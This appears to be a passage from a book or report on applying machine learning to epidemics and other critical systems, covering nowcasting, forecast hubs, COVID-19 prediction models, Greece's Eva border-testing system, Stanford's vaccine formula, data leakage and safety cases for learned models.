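Suppose an agency normally receives reports of 30% of a day's cases on the same day, 60% by the next day and 85% by the day after.

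| Day | Reported so far | Share normally reported | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days ago | 85 | 85% | 100 |
| Yesterday | 66 | 60% | 110 |
| Today | 36 | 30% | 120 |

The outbreak is growing by about 10% a day, even though the raw counts are falling steeply. Today's estimate is the least certain. If each case independently has a 30% chance of being reported to the agency on the first day, an estimate of 120 has a standard deviation of about 17, compared with about 4 for the estimate from two days ago. The agency should therefore publish a range with each estimate.

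The method fails if delays change. If illness among laboratory staff cuts the same-day share to 20%, today's 120 cases produce only 24 reports, and the formula gives an estimate of 80. Laboratories are most likely to fall behind during a surge, so the nowcast may show a false decline just when hospitals need a warning. Nowcasting also can't correct for a change in testing policy.

*Collaborative Nowcasting of COVID-19 Hospitalization Incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight nowcasting methods in real time from November 2021 to April 2022. The methods removed much of the bias caused by reporting delays. Most teams underestimated how many reports would arrive very late, so their estimates were slightly too low, and nearly all gave uncertainty ranges that were too narrow. The average of all the methods did best for the most recent days.

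Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used Google searches to estimate current influenza levels without waiting for reports. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, compared 50 million common queries with past records of doctor visits and kept the 45 that together matched best. With so many candidates, some can match by coincidence, because many things besides influenza peak in winter. The model badly underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which arrived in spring.

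Google revised the model, but it later overestimated influenza instead. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google had caused a distribution shift by changing its search engine, which altered what people searched for. A simple projection from official counts was more accurate, even though the counts were about two weeks old. Combining this projection with Google's estimates was more accurate still, so the searches did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

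### How forecast hubs work

A forecast hub collects forecasts from many research teams in a common format by a weekly deadline. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, FluSight, since 2013, and the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020. A team typically submits 23 quantiles of a quantity such as hospital admissions for each state and each of the next few weeks. The deadline prevents teams from adjusting a forecast after seeing the outcome.

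Hubs compare forecasts by the weighted interval score, which is twice the average quantile loss over the submitted quantiles. Lower scores are better. Suppose a team forecasts 80, 100 and 130 admissions for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. If 105 patients arrive, each quantile has a loss of 2.5, and the score is 5. If 140 arrive, the losses are 6, 20 and 9, and the score is 23.3. Organisers also score a baseline whose central forecast repeats the latest week's value.

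The hub then combines the submissions, usually by taking the median of the teams' forecasts for each quantile, so that one absurd entry has little effect. The benefit of combining is easiest to show with a simple average of single-number forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − their variance

If three models forecast 80, 110 and 140 admissions and 100 patients arrive, the models' average squared error is 700. The average forecast, 110, has a squared error of only 100. The difference, 600, is the variance of the three forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average forecast can never exceed the models' average squared error. The best model may still beat the average forecast, but the best model changes from month to month and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

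*Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the combined forecast was the most consistently accurate for US COVID-19 deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. A third of the 27 individual models evaluated failed to beat the baseline.

*Evaluation of FluSight Influenza Forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 Seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) ranked the combined forecast second in the first season and fifth in the second. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline, which repeats last week's number, in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. An agency that buys a single model therefore takes a considerable risk of getting forecasts worse than the baseline.

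### Failure at turning points

Combining forecasts helps little if all the models are wrong in the same direction. If three models forecast 60, 70 and 80 admissions at the start of a new wave and 150 patients arrive, their average squared error is about 6,467. Averaging the forecasts reduces this by only about 67, the variance of the forecasts, and the average forecast of 70 is still 80 patients too low. Models tend to err together at turning points because they extrapolate from the same recent counts, which do not yet show the change.

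*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 9.7 million real-time forecasts of weekly cases. Ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Hospitals needed the forecasts most in those weeks, and a manager who has learned to trust a usually reliable range may send staff home just before a surge.

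From May 2021 to June 2022, WHO used uncertain predictions sensibly, as recommendations for staff to review. An algorithm used daily cases and deaths to propose an alert level for each country, which ensured that every country was reviewed regularly. Staff then considered factors the algorithm did not include, such as new variants, pressure on hospitals and how far they trusted the data, before WHO's regional and global teams agreed on a final level. In some cases this led to the rapid release of funds, oxygen and testing supplies.

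### Language models as forecasters

*Advancing Real-Time Infectious Disease Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PandemicLLM, a language model adapted to forecast trends in hospital admissions in each US state one and three weeks ahead. Its inputs are recent hospital data and descriptions of the state's policies, its population and the variants in circulation. It classifies the trend into one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. The researchers report that it outperformed existing models in tests covering 19 months and all 50 states.

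The approach could in principle help at turning points, because news of a more infectious variant may arrive before admissions rise. But despite the paper's title, the researchers made these forecasts after the pandemic waves had occurred. A language model may have learned about a wave from its original training text, even if it never received the later hospital data. A category is also less useful than a set of quantiles to a hospital deciding how many beds to open.

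*An AI System to Help Scientists Write Expert-Level Empirical Software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses a language model to write forecasting programs. The system scores each program on past data and keeps revising the most promising versions. It produced 14 programs that beat the CDC's combined forecast for COVID-19 hospital admissions. An agency can read and rerun the code, which makes this approach easier to assure than asking a language model for the forecast itself.

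This comparison was also retrospective, while the teams behind the combined forecast had made their predictions without knowing how the season would go. A search through many programs can pick one that fits past data by luck. If 100 programs were equally good and chance moved each one's measured error by about 3%, the best would typically look 7 or 8% better than average. Using only the data that forecasters had at each point in the season makes the test fairer, but submitting the program to a hub for a full season would provide much stronger evidence.

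A forecasting model that succeeds in one country may not succeed in another. *EpiGIS pro* compared several conventional models and found that one clearly beat a seasonal baseline for the United States, but not for Germany or Japan, where there were fewer cases to learn from.

### When people respond to a forecast

An epidemic forecast, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because people may respond by cutting their contacts. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average and each round of infection takes five days. If one round has 1,000 infections, a forecast that assumes no change in behaviour predicts about 5,060 in the fourth round after it, 20 days later. If the forecast persuades people to cut their contacts by 40% after two rounds, each person then infects only 0.9 others, and the fourth round has about 1,820 infections. The forecast was far too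 high because publishing it prevented thousands of infections.

The forecaster can't fix this by predicting 1,820 instead, because people who see the lower number may carry on as usual, and infections would then reach 5,060. More data would not settle which number to publish, because the outcome depends partly on which one people see. It is more honest to publish projections for stated conditions, such as contacts staying the same or falling by 40%. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has asked several teams to do this for a shared set of scenarios. Such projections are harder to check than forecasts, because evaluators can score them directly only if their conditions come about.

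Mechanistic models, which calculate how infection passes between people, are well suited to these questions. The simplest divides a population of *N* into *S* people who can still catch the disease, *I* who are infectious and the rest, who have recovered. Each day brings

new infections = *βSI*/*N*

recoveries = *γI*

where *β* combines the rate of contact with the chance of infection, and *γ* is the rate of recovery. Cutting contacts by 40% lowers *β* by 40%, and the model then calculates what follows, even if no government has ever imposed that restriction.

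A model that learns only from past epidemics may get the effect of restrictions backwards. Governments usually impose restrictions when infections are rising, so the model could learn to predict more infections when restrictions are in place. The climate emulators that could not separate the effects of warm seas and carbon dioxide had the same problem. A mechanistic model builds in the direction of the effect, but someone still has to supply its size, and the forecast can be wrong if people don't behave as assumed. If the restriction cuts contacts by only 25%, each infected person infects 1.125 others on average and the epidemic keeps growing.

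Some researchers combine the two approaches. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) adds responses to policy and news to an epidemic model. It can use a language model, but only to extract the dates and strength of policies and media events from text, and the software stores the answers so that others can repeat the calculation. The researchers tested the method on outbreaks on a cruise ship with 3,711 people, in a boarding school with 763 pupils and in a school district with 8,150 pupils and staff. Small communities with well-recorded outbreaks are good for studying behaviour, but they provide little evidence about a country where millions of people hear conflicting advice.

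A much larger project, PANDAI, began in September 2026 under the University of Oxford with WHO as a partner. Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *€8 million Horizon Europe grant to launch next-generation initiative* describes plans to train an AI model on epidemiological data and to simulate measures such as local lockdowns before officials adopt them. The team will validate the platform on mosquito-borne viruses, respiratory viruses and mpox. To validate the simulations, the team would need randomised trials, or comparisons between similar places that adopted different policies for reasons unrelated to their infection rates. Accurate forecasts would not be enough, because the historical data cover only the policies that governments chose.

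## Diagnosing patients and allocating tests in a pandemic

When laboratory tests ran short in 2020, researchers built models to detect COVID-19 in chest images or predict who would become seriously ill. They published hundreds of these models, but very few were fit for use. In the same year, Greece used machine learning to choose which arriving travellers to test, and found many more infections than random testing would have.

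### Hundreds of models, few of them usable

In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed these models as they appeared. By April 2020 they had found 66, 34 of which diagnosed the disease from medical images. They rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias, so the models would probably perform worse on new patients than their developers reported.

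In their final update, from 2022, Wynants and colleagues screened 126,978 titles and found 731 models and validations (tests of an existing model on new patients). Laboratory tests were widely available by then, so they assessed only the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how an illness would develop. They rated 29 of these (5%) at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk.

The result for imaging was worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for studies of models that used chest X-rays or CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 415 passed a first screening and 62 of those passed a quality check. None of the models in those 62 studies was of potential clinical use.

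The most common fault Wynants and colleagues found was too little data, which affected 67% of the 606 entries. A typical new model was built on data from about 400 patients, of whom about 70 had the outcome it was meant to predict. In an extreme case, developers built a model of severe disease from two blood measurements in 105 children, only eight of whom were severely ill. They reported a perfect score, but measured it on the same 105 children. With so few severe cases, blood measurements can easily match the severity of illness by coincidence, as search terms could match flu cases in Google Flu Trends.

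Other studies left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose 60 of 100 patients have gone home, 20 have died and 20 are still in hospital, of whom two will later die. Leaving out those still in hospital gives a death rate of 25% instead of the true 22%. Calibration plots can reveal such errors, but were available for only 26% of the entries. Developers had nevertheless turned 42% of the new models into web calculators, score sheets and other tools that a doctor could use at once.

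Eight models performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Four of them, the QCovid models, estimate the risk of hospital admission or death for people in the UK, and their developers used records of about six million people. When tested on new data, these models underestimated the danger to high-risk patients until the researchers recalibrated them. Wynants and colleagues recommend further validation of all eight, preferably by independent teams.

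### What the X-ray models had learned

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks the way the developers of several recent imaging models had, then investigated what the networks had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, which other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients from a single US hospital.

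Any difference between the collections, including the style of the letters marking a patient's left or right side, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. A network could score well just by recognising which collection an image came from. This is shortcut learning, the same fault that led a climate emulator to rely on carbon dioxide instead of sea temperature.

The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first two collections, even though the infected and uninfected Spanish patients came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues had kept all of each patient's X-rays in either the training or the test data, so data leakage can't explain the high initial scores. Simpler networks showed the same drop in performance.

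Maps of the pixels that most influenced each prediction sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart, which radiologists don't normally use to diagnose COVID-19. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, enough to turn odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1,000 to 1. Moving another uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold. In each test, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

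Testing at another hospital is necessary, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. If more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a network that recognises male chests will score above chance at both without detecting any disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' position appeared in both datasets, so even the performance that remained on the Spanish data was partly spurious. They concluded that only a minority of the original performance came from signs of COVID-19.

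Better data can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that images of infected and uninfected patients differed in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of usable COVID-19 imaging models, and cautions that more data does not necessarily help. It presents software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from the same year, cites sensitivity and specificity above 90% for COVID-19 imaging. Buyers should ask whether the test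 images behind such figures came from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

High accuracy on COVID-19 images would not validate a model for a newer outbreak. In the first weeks of a new outbreak, developers would again have a few images of infected patients from the places affected first and large archives of images of uninfected patients from elsewhere, the combination that led models to learn shortcuts in 2020.

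### How Greece chose whom to test

Greece's border-testing system, Eva, ran at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November 2020, and Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. In August and September Greece could test only about a sixth of arriving households, and roughly 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and sex of the person who completed it.

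Eva first grouped travellers into types, starting with one type per country. Each week, it searched the past two weeks' test results for regions with unusually high infection rates. It used a regression called LASSO, which penalises every extra factor and so keeps only those that clearly improve the predictions. Each region that LASSO kept became its own type. LASSO never kept age or sex, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

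Eva then estimated each type's prevalence, the share of its travellers who were infected. Dividing positive results by tests works badly when infections are so rare. One positive in 50 tests suggests a prevalence of 2%, while none suggests zero. On 1 September, this simple method had a larger average squared error than assuming that no country had any infections at all. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the average for countries under the same entry rules:

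estimated prevalence = (*a* + positives) ÷ (*a* + *b* + tests)

Here *a* and *b* work like counts of positives and negatives from earlier tests, and Eva calculated them from recent results across those countries. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 199.6, they are equivalent to 200 earlier tests, of which 0.2% were positive. One positive in 50 tests then gives an estimate of 0.56% instead of 2%. For a type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests, the estimate is 1.93%, because its own results far outweigh the equivalent of 200 earlier tests.

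Finally, Eva allocated the tests by giving each type a score that increased with both its estimated prevalence and the uncertainty of that estimate, then assigning each test to the type with the highest score. If it had tested only the types with the highest estimates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others and could have missed a sudden rise in prevalence. Balancing the use of current knowledge against the need to gather more is a standard problem in reinforcement learning.

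Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so without an adjustment the same type would have kept the highest score all day. Eva reduced a type's uncertainty as soon as it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. The team also tuned the system so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight. On average, 500 tests a fortnight detect two or three infections each fortnight at a prevalence of 0.5%, and one every four weeks at 0.1%.

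Laboratories saved supplies by pooling samples from five people and testing them individually only if the pool was positive. If 2 in 1,000 travellers are infected, independently of one another, about 1% of pools are positive, and testing five people takes about 1.05 tests on average.

Eva's test allocations took effect automatically, within budgets that officials set for each entry point, but it could only recommend requiring travellers from a risky country to test negative before departure. That requirement cut non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, and officials wanted to weigh other factors before imposing it.

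### Measuring the benefit without a trial

Greece did not run a randomised trial comparing Eva with random testing, so Bastani and colleagues used Eva's results to estimate what random testing would have found. Their method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each positive result by one divided by that traveller's chance of being tested. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 tests are available for 10,000 travellers of two types.

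| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Infections found | 10 | 1 |
| Weight of each infection found | 2 | 18 |
| Estimated infections among all arrivals | 20 | 18 |

The estimated total is 38 infections. Randomly testing a tenth of the travellers would find about 3.8 of these infections, while targeted testing found 11, or 2.9 times as many. The method requires testing some travellers of every type, so the tests that Eva used to reduce uncertainty also made it possible to evaluate the system. The ratio can still depend on very few cases. One more positive test among type B travellers would have lowered it to 2.1.

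By this method, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in August and September as random testing would have. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same figure for the version published in *Nature*. The advantage fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test 31% of them instead of 18%. Targeting helps less when a larger share of travellers can be tested, and it would not help at all if everyone were tested.

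A fairer comparison is with methods that use the same forms but choose whom to test by the published cases, deaths or share of positive tests in each traveller's country. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these methods would have in the peak season, and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. One reason is that published case counts most often lagged nine days behind infections among travellers.

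Eva's designers also evaluated it, and they counted infections found at the border, not illness prevented in Greece. Their evidence is still much stronger than the imaging models' test scores, because it comes from laboratory results for the travellers Greece was using the system on.

Testing under Eva burdened some travellers more than others. Those selected had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for their results. Even in a traveller type with 2% prevalence, 49 out of 50 people tested were uninfected, and Eva had selected them because of where they came from. The designers limited the intrusion by not asking for details such as occupation, although these might have improved the predictions.

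### Stanford's vaccine formula

Allocation can also go badly wrong without machine learning. In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, used a formula to rank its staff for COVID-19 vaccines. The AI Incident Database's *Frontline workers protest at Stanford after hospital distributed vaccine to administrators* describes the formula as rules-based. Only seven of the first 5,000 doses were designated for residents, doctors in training who worked closely with COVID-19 patients, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). The hospital had about 1,300 residents and fellows on the front line, and managers blamed the algorithm (BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020)).

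Stanford Medicine's vaccine allocation formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48 that took account of age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. In Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), residents said they received zero points for location because they had no assigned unit, and fewer points for age because they were young.

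Suppose such a formula gives up to one point each for age and exposure. A 64-year-old who works from home might score 0.9 for age and 0 for exposure. A 29-year-old who works on a COVID-19 ward should score 0.2 for age and 1 for exposure, which puts her first with a total of 1.2. But if her ward is missing from the records and the formula treats that as zero exposure, her total is only 0.2 and she ranks second. A person should review cases with missing information, so that they don't simply get a low score.

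The weight on age was a separate problem. In Government Technology, the epidemiologist Whitney Robinson criticised the use of age to rank people already selected for their exposure, which could put executives working from home ahead of young doctors who treat patients. KQED reported a letter in which the chief residents complained that some of the senior faculty chosen had worked from home since March.

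Fairness depends on the purpose of the vaccine. If the aim is to prevent deaths among staff, age should weigh heavily, because COVID-19 is far more dangerous to older people. If the aim is to protect the most exposed staff or keep wards running, residents should come earlier. Data alone can't determine the aim, so a hospital should choose it openly before writing a formula or training a model. It should then count the doses by job and age group before releasing the list. At Stanford, this count would have exposed the problem immediately. Residents warned the vaccine task force, which allegedly left the list unchanged. Stanford dropped the formula after about 100 residents and fellows protested.

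### Why Eva worked and the imaging models did not

Eva had an easier task than the imaging models. Laboratory tests provided the diagnoses, so Eva only had to select travellers for testing better than the alternatives did. Its estimates could be quite inaccurate and still improve on random testing. If an imaging model missed an infection, a contagious patient could end up on an ordinary ward.

Eva's data also came from the same population of travellers it was used to screen. Every type of traveller took the same laboratory test at the same borders, and Eva discarded results after 16 days. If an estimate was wrong, new results could begin to correct it within two days, even for types that Eva had rated low-risk. Many developers of imaging models had instead combined old image collections from different places, so they needed a separate study in a particular hospital to find out how their models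 would perform there.

Eva's designers knew who would use it and for what. They met the Greek government's COVID-19 committee twice a week, and officials could see each type's estimate and its uncertainty on a dashboard. By contrast, Wynants and colleagues found that reports of prediction models were often unclear about when doctors should use the model and for which patients.

If a hospital runs short of laboratory tests in a future outbreak, it could use an imaging model to help decide which patients to test first, similar to how Greece used Eva. This use would be subject to the rules on triage systems. Staff would also test a random sample of the patients the model ranked low, so the hospital could start measuring the model's errors on its own patients within days, before any doctor relied on it for a diagnosis.

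## Testing a model before anyone relies on it

The COVID-19 imaging models did well on familiar image collections but badly at new hospitals. A good score on past data is therefore a weak reason to install a model, though it does justify further testing.

### Six stages, from replay to full use

A team can order its tests so that a model gains influence only as the evidence for it grows. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes most of the stages below. The entry and exit criteria are examples, and a team should write down its own before it sees any results.

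| Stage | What the team does | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Runs the model on past data as if each day were live | The function, operating range and pass marks are in writing, and developers cannot see the test data | The model beats the current method and a simple rule on the score that matters for the decision, including in the tightest hours |
| Stress tests | Gives it extreme, rare and faulty inputs | Operating staff have agreed on a list of feared events | No output inside the operating range is dangerous, and the team knows where the model breaks down outside it |
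| Simulation | Connects it to a simulated grid or hospital, so that its outputs have effects | The simulator reproduces recorded events, including bad ones | The whole system stays within its limits in every scenario, even when the output is late or missing |
| Shadow operation | Runs it on live data without using the output | Live data feeds and logging work | Errors match those in replay through at least one difficult season |
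| Limited use | Uses it in one district or at a lower authority level | Staff have practised the fallback, and a written rule says when to stop | A preset period passes without a dangerous result |
| Full use | Uses it at the intended authority level | A named manager accepts the safety case | Never for good: a changed model, or errors beyond the set limits, sends it back to an earlier stage |

Later stages of testing catch faults that earlier ones can't. Replaying past data can't show whether a model's proposal would overload a line, because the recorded data don't change in response. A simulator can show such effects, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often represent sensor noise poorly, and they require evidence that the simulator resembles the real environment. A grid team could give its simulator data from the minutes before a past disturbance and check whether it reproduces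 the voltages that followed.

Shadow operation reveals late data feeds, changed units and computers that are too slow. It can't show how staff would respond to the output, because they aren't using it. Hawkins and colleagues' example of limited use is an eye-disease model that advises a hospital's clinicians for six months while they continue to make every diagnosis. A climate emulator can't have a meaningful shadow period, because the climate it projects is decades away, so it depends more on the second and third stages.

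### Why replay flatters a model

Replay gives misleadingly good results when the model receives information it wouldn't have in real use, a problem called data leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. It includes 16 of the 62 COVID-19 imaging studies that Roberts and colleagues examined. The totals don't show what share of research is affected, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered existing reviews instead of sampling papers. They regard their count as a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

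They describe eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first group, the training and test data are not properly separated. Suppose a developer has readings from 500 weather stations and keeps the ten that best predict demand over the whole record, including the test years. The developer has then used the test data to design the model. Filling gaps in the data with averages that include the test years causes the same problem.

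The second group consists of inputs the model shouldn't have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A blackout model would have a similar advantage if its inputs included the operator's emergency orders. In the third group, the test data don't represent the cases the claim is about, as when researchers leave out borderline patients, who are the hardest to diagnose.

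Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies of civil war prediction. Several papers in leading journals had reported that complex models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such claim in their review depended on leakage, and the advantage disappeared once they corrected it. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so a buyer should ask for the code and data as well as the test report. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form that developers can use to justify a claim that their model is free of leakage.

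Random splitting can easily cause leakage in time-ordered data. If developers randomly put a fifth of all hours in the test set, 96% of the test hours will have at least one adjacent hour in the training data. If demand was 10,000 MW at 5 p.m. and 10,400 MW at 7 p.m., a flexible model can estimate about 10,200 MW for 6 p.m. without learning anything about what drives demand. An operator forecasting demand for an hour tomorrow doesn't have data from the hour after it.

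The remedy is to train on data up to a date, test on the following month, add that month to the training data and repeat. This also imitates how an operator would retrain the model. The split between training and test data should not fall in the middle of a heatwave or epidemic wave, because the model could learn much about the second half from the first.

A time-ordered split still leaks if the inputs contain later corrections. The test needs the data vintage that staff would have had when they made the decision. Each sector has its own version of the error:

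- **Grid:** A failed meter makes yesterday's demand look like 9,700 MW, and the operator corrects it to 10,000 MW a week later. In replay the model receives the corrected figure, but a live forecast made this morning would have started 300 MW too low.
- **Weather:** A reanalysis of the atmosphere at midnight can draw on observations made several hours later. A test forecast that starts from it has information that no forecaster had at midnight.
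- **Disease:** In the earlier nowcasting example, an agency had 36 reports on the day for what was probably 120 cases. A model replayed on final counts receives 120.

To prevent this, the organisation should store with every value both the time of the event and the time the figure arrived. When the software replays a past decision, it then hides every figure that had not yet arrived. Scoring should still use the corrected outcomes, since they are closest to what happened. An organisation that has overwritten its old figures can start an archive now and use shadow operation to save each version of the figures as it arrives.

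### Stress tests for events that have never happened

Even a perfect replay tests a model only on events in the record. Schmidt and colleagues note that many recent machine-learning climate studies don't test whether the model still works outside its training conditions.

A team can test a model on the worst events on record by leaving them out of its training data. For example, it might train a demand model only on days below 32 °C and test it on hotter ones. If the forecasts are on average 50 MW too low between 32 and 34 °C, 120 MW too low between 34 and 36 °C, and 260 MW too low between 36 and 38 °C, the team has good reason not to trust the model at 40 °C. The team must also remove the rest of each hot spell from the training data, including the cooler nights. This tests the method of building the model rather than the version that goes into use, which will have trained on the hot days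 too. That version may do better at 37 °C, but 40 °C will still be outside its training range, as 37 °C was for the test version.

The second approach is to simulate an event that didn't happen. Schmidt and colleagues point out that such counterfactuals suit physics-based simulators, in which a modeller can change one influence and leave the rest alone. The uniform-warming test for climate emulators works this way. For an outbreak model, a team could simulate an epidemic that spreads twice as fast as any on record, pass the infections through a simulated reporting system in which laboratories fall behind, and see how soon the forecasts rise. The team would know the true number of infections, which real data never provide. A model can pass by matching the simulator's mistakes, so the test is worth repeating with a second simulator built on different assumptions.

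Finally, experienced staff can write scenarios, which are imagined sequences of events that could occur during the system's life. Hawkins and colleagues call for a defined set of them. Before April 2025 no European record contained a cascade like the Iberian one, but engineers already understood each step and could have combined them into a scenario. Scenario writers should also combine ordinary faults, such as a temperature feed that stops updating on the morning of a public holiday.

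Often nobody knows the exact correct output for such a scenario, but the team can set conditions that any acceptable output must meet. For example, the forecast for winter demand should rise when the temperature input falls by five degrees, and a missing input should trigger a warning.

If a model fails at isolated test points, the team should test more densely around them to find out how far the failures extend. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network for predicting a vehicle's stopping distance that is safe at every tested combination of weather values except three, but the size of the unsafe regions around those three is unknown. For some models that approximate power-grid calculations, the team can instead prove a worst-case bound that holds across a whole region of inputs, including the points between tests.

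Estimating how often a model will fail in use requires a sample of normal operation, and the sample must be very large if failures are rare. The share of stress tests that the model passes does not provide this estimate, because the team chose the cases.

### How little a clean record proves

As with the safety integrity levels, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent trials without failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *p*. Put the other way round, after *n* clean runs the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

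3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

A grid operator who wants to show that a proxy gives fewer than one dangerous output per 100,000 dispatch runs therefore needs about 300,000 runs without one. At one run every five minutes, that test takes 2.9 years and rules out only failure rates of roughly one a year or higher. A single dangerous output during the test would raise the requirement to about 474,000 runs, or 4.5 years.

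The real wait is longer, because successive runs are not independent. Demand, weather and the grid's layout hardly change in five minutes, so a proxy that is right at 3:00 will almost certainly be right at 3:05. If conditions change enough for a new independent trial only once an hour, collecting 300,000 trials would take 34 years.

For rare conditions, the record may contain almost no trials at all. If those three years included two severe heatwaves and the proxy handled both, the exact 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 78%. (The 3/*n* rule would give 150%, which shows why it needs more than a handful of cases.)

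The count also assumes that the model stays the same. ERCOT retrains its battery forecasts every day, so strictly speaking each day's model has no track record. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. A team that frequently updates its model has to argue that its training method reliably produces safe models, and test that method on many past dates.

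A separate check on the output can make a low failure rate much easier to demonstrate. Suppose a proxy gives no dangerous output in 3,000 runs, each from a different day of the past ten years. Its failure rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000. If a conventional program that calculates the power flows also blocks all 300 dangerous outputs the team gives it, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 trials, instead of the 300,000 needed without the check. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism, so the result here is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

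The multiplication is valid only if the 300 test cases resemble the dangerous outputs the proxy would produce in use. If the proxy and the program both rely on a database that wrongly lists an open line as connected, the program could miss every resulting overload.

### Building a safety case

A safety case sets out this kind of reasoning so that other people can check it. It is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

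AMLAS, the method by Hawkins and colleagues, builds the safety case for a learned model while developers are still working on it. It has six stages:

1. Take the safety requirements that the model must satisfy from the hazard analysis of the whole system.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Collect data that cover the intended conditions, and keep some for independent testing.
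4. Train the model, test it internally and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Have people independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have not seen, or prove properties of it mathematically.
6. Connect the model to the rest of the system and show that the whole remains safe when the model is wrong.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument, and a bad result sends the team back to an earlier stage. The paperwork is considerable, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before use. A demand-forecasting model fits this description, but an agent that learns to switch lines by trial and error only partly fits.

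A safety case for a demand forecast might make this main claim: "Between −5 and 35 °C, scheduling plants with this forecast makes load shedding no more likely than scheduling them with the current one." The table outlines the argument for this claim, using invented figures.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches the hazard | The hazard analysis shows that low forecasts cause shortages, so the model must give a 97.5% quantile for evening demand | Plants break down more often in the cold, when demand is also highest |
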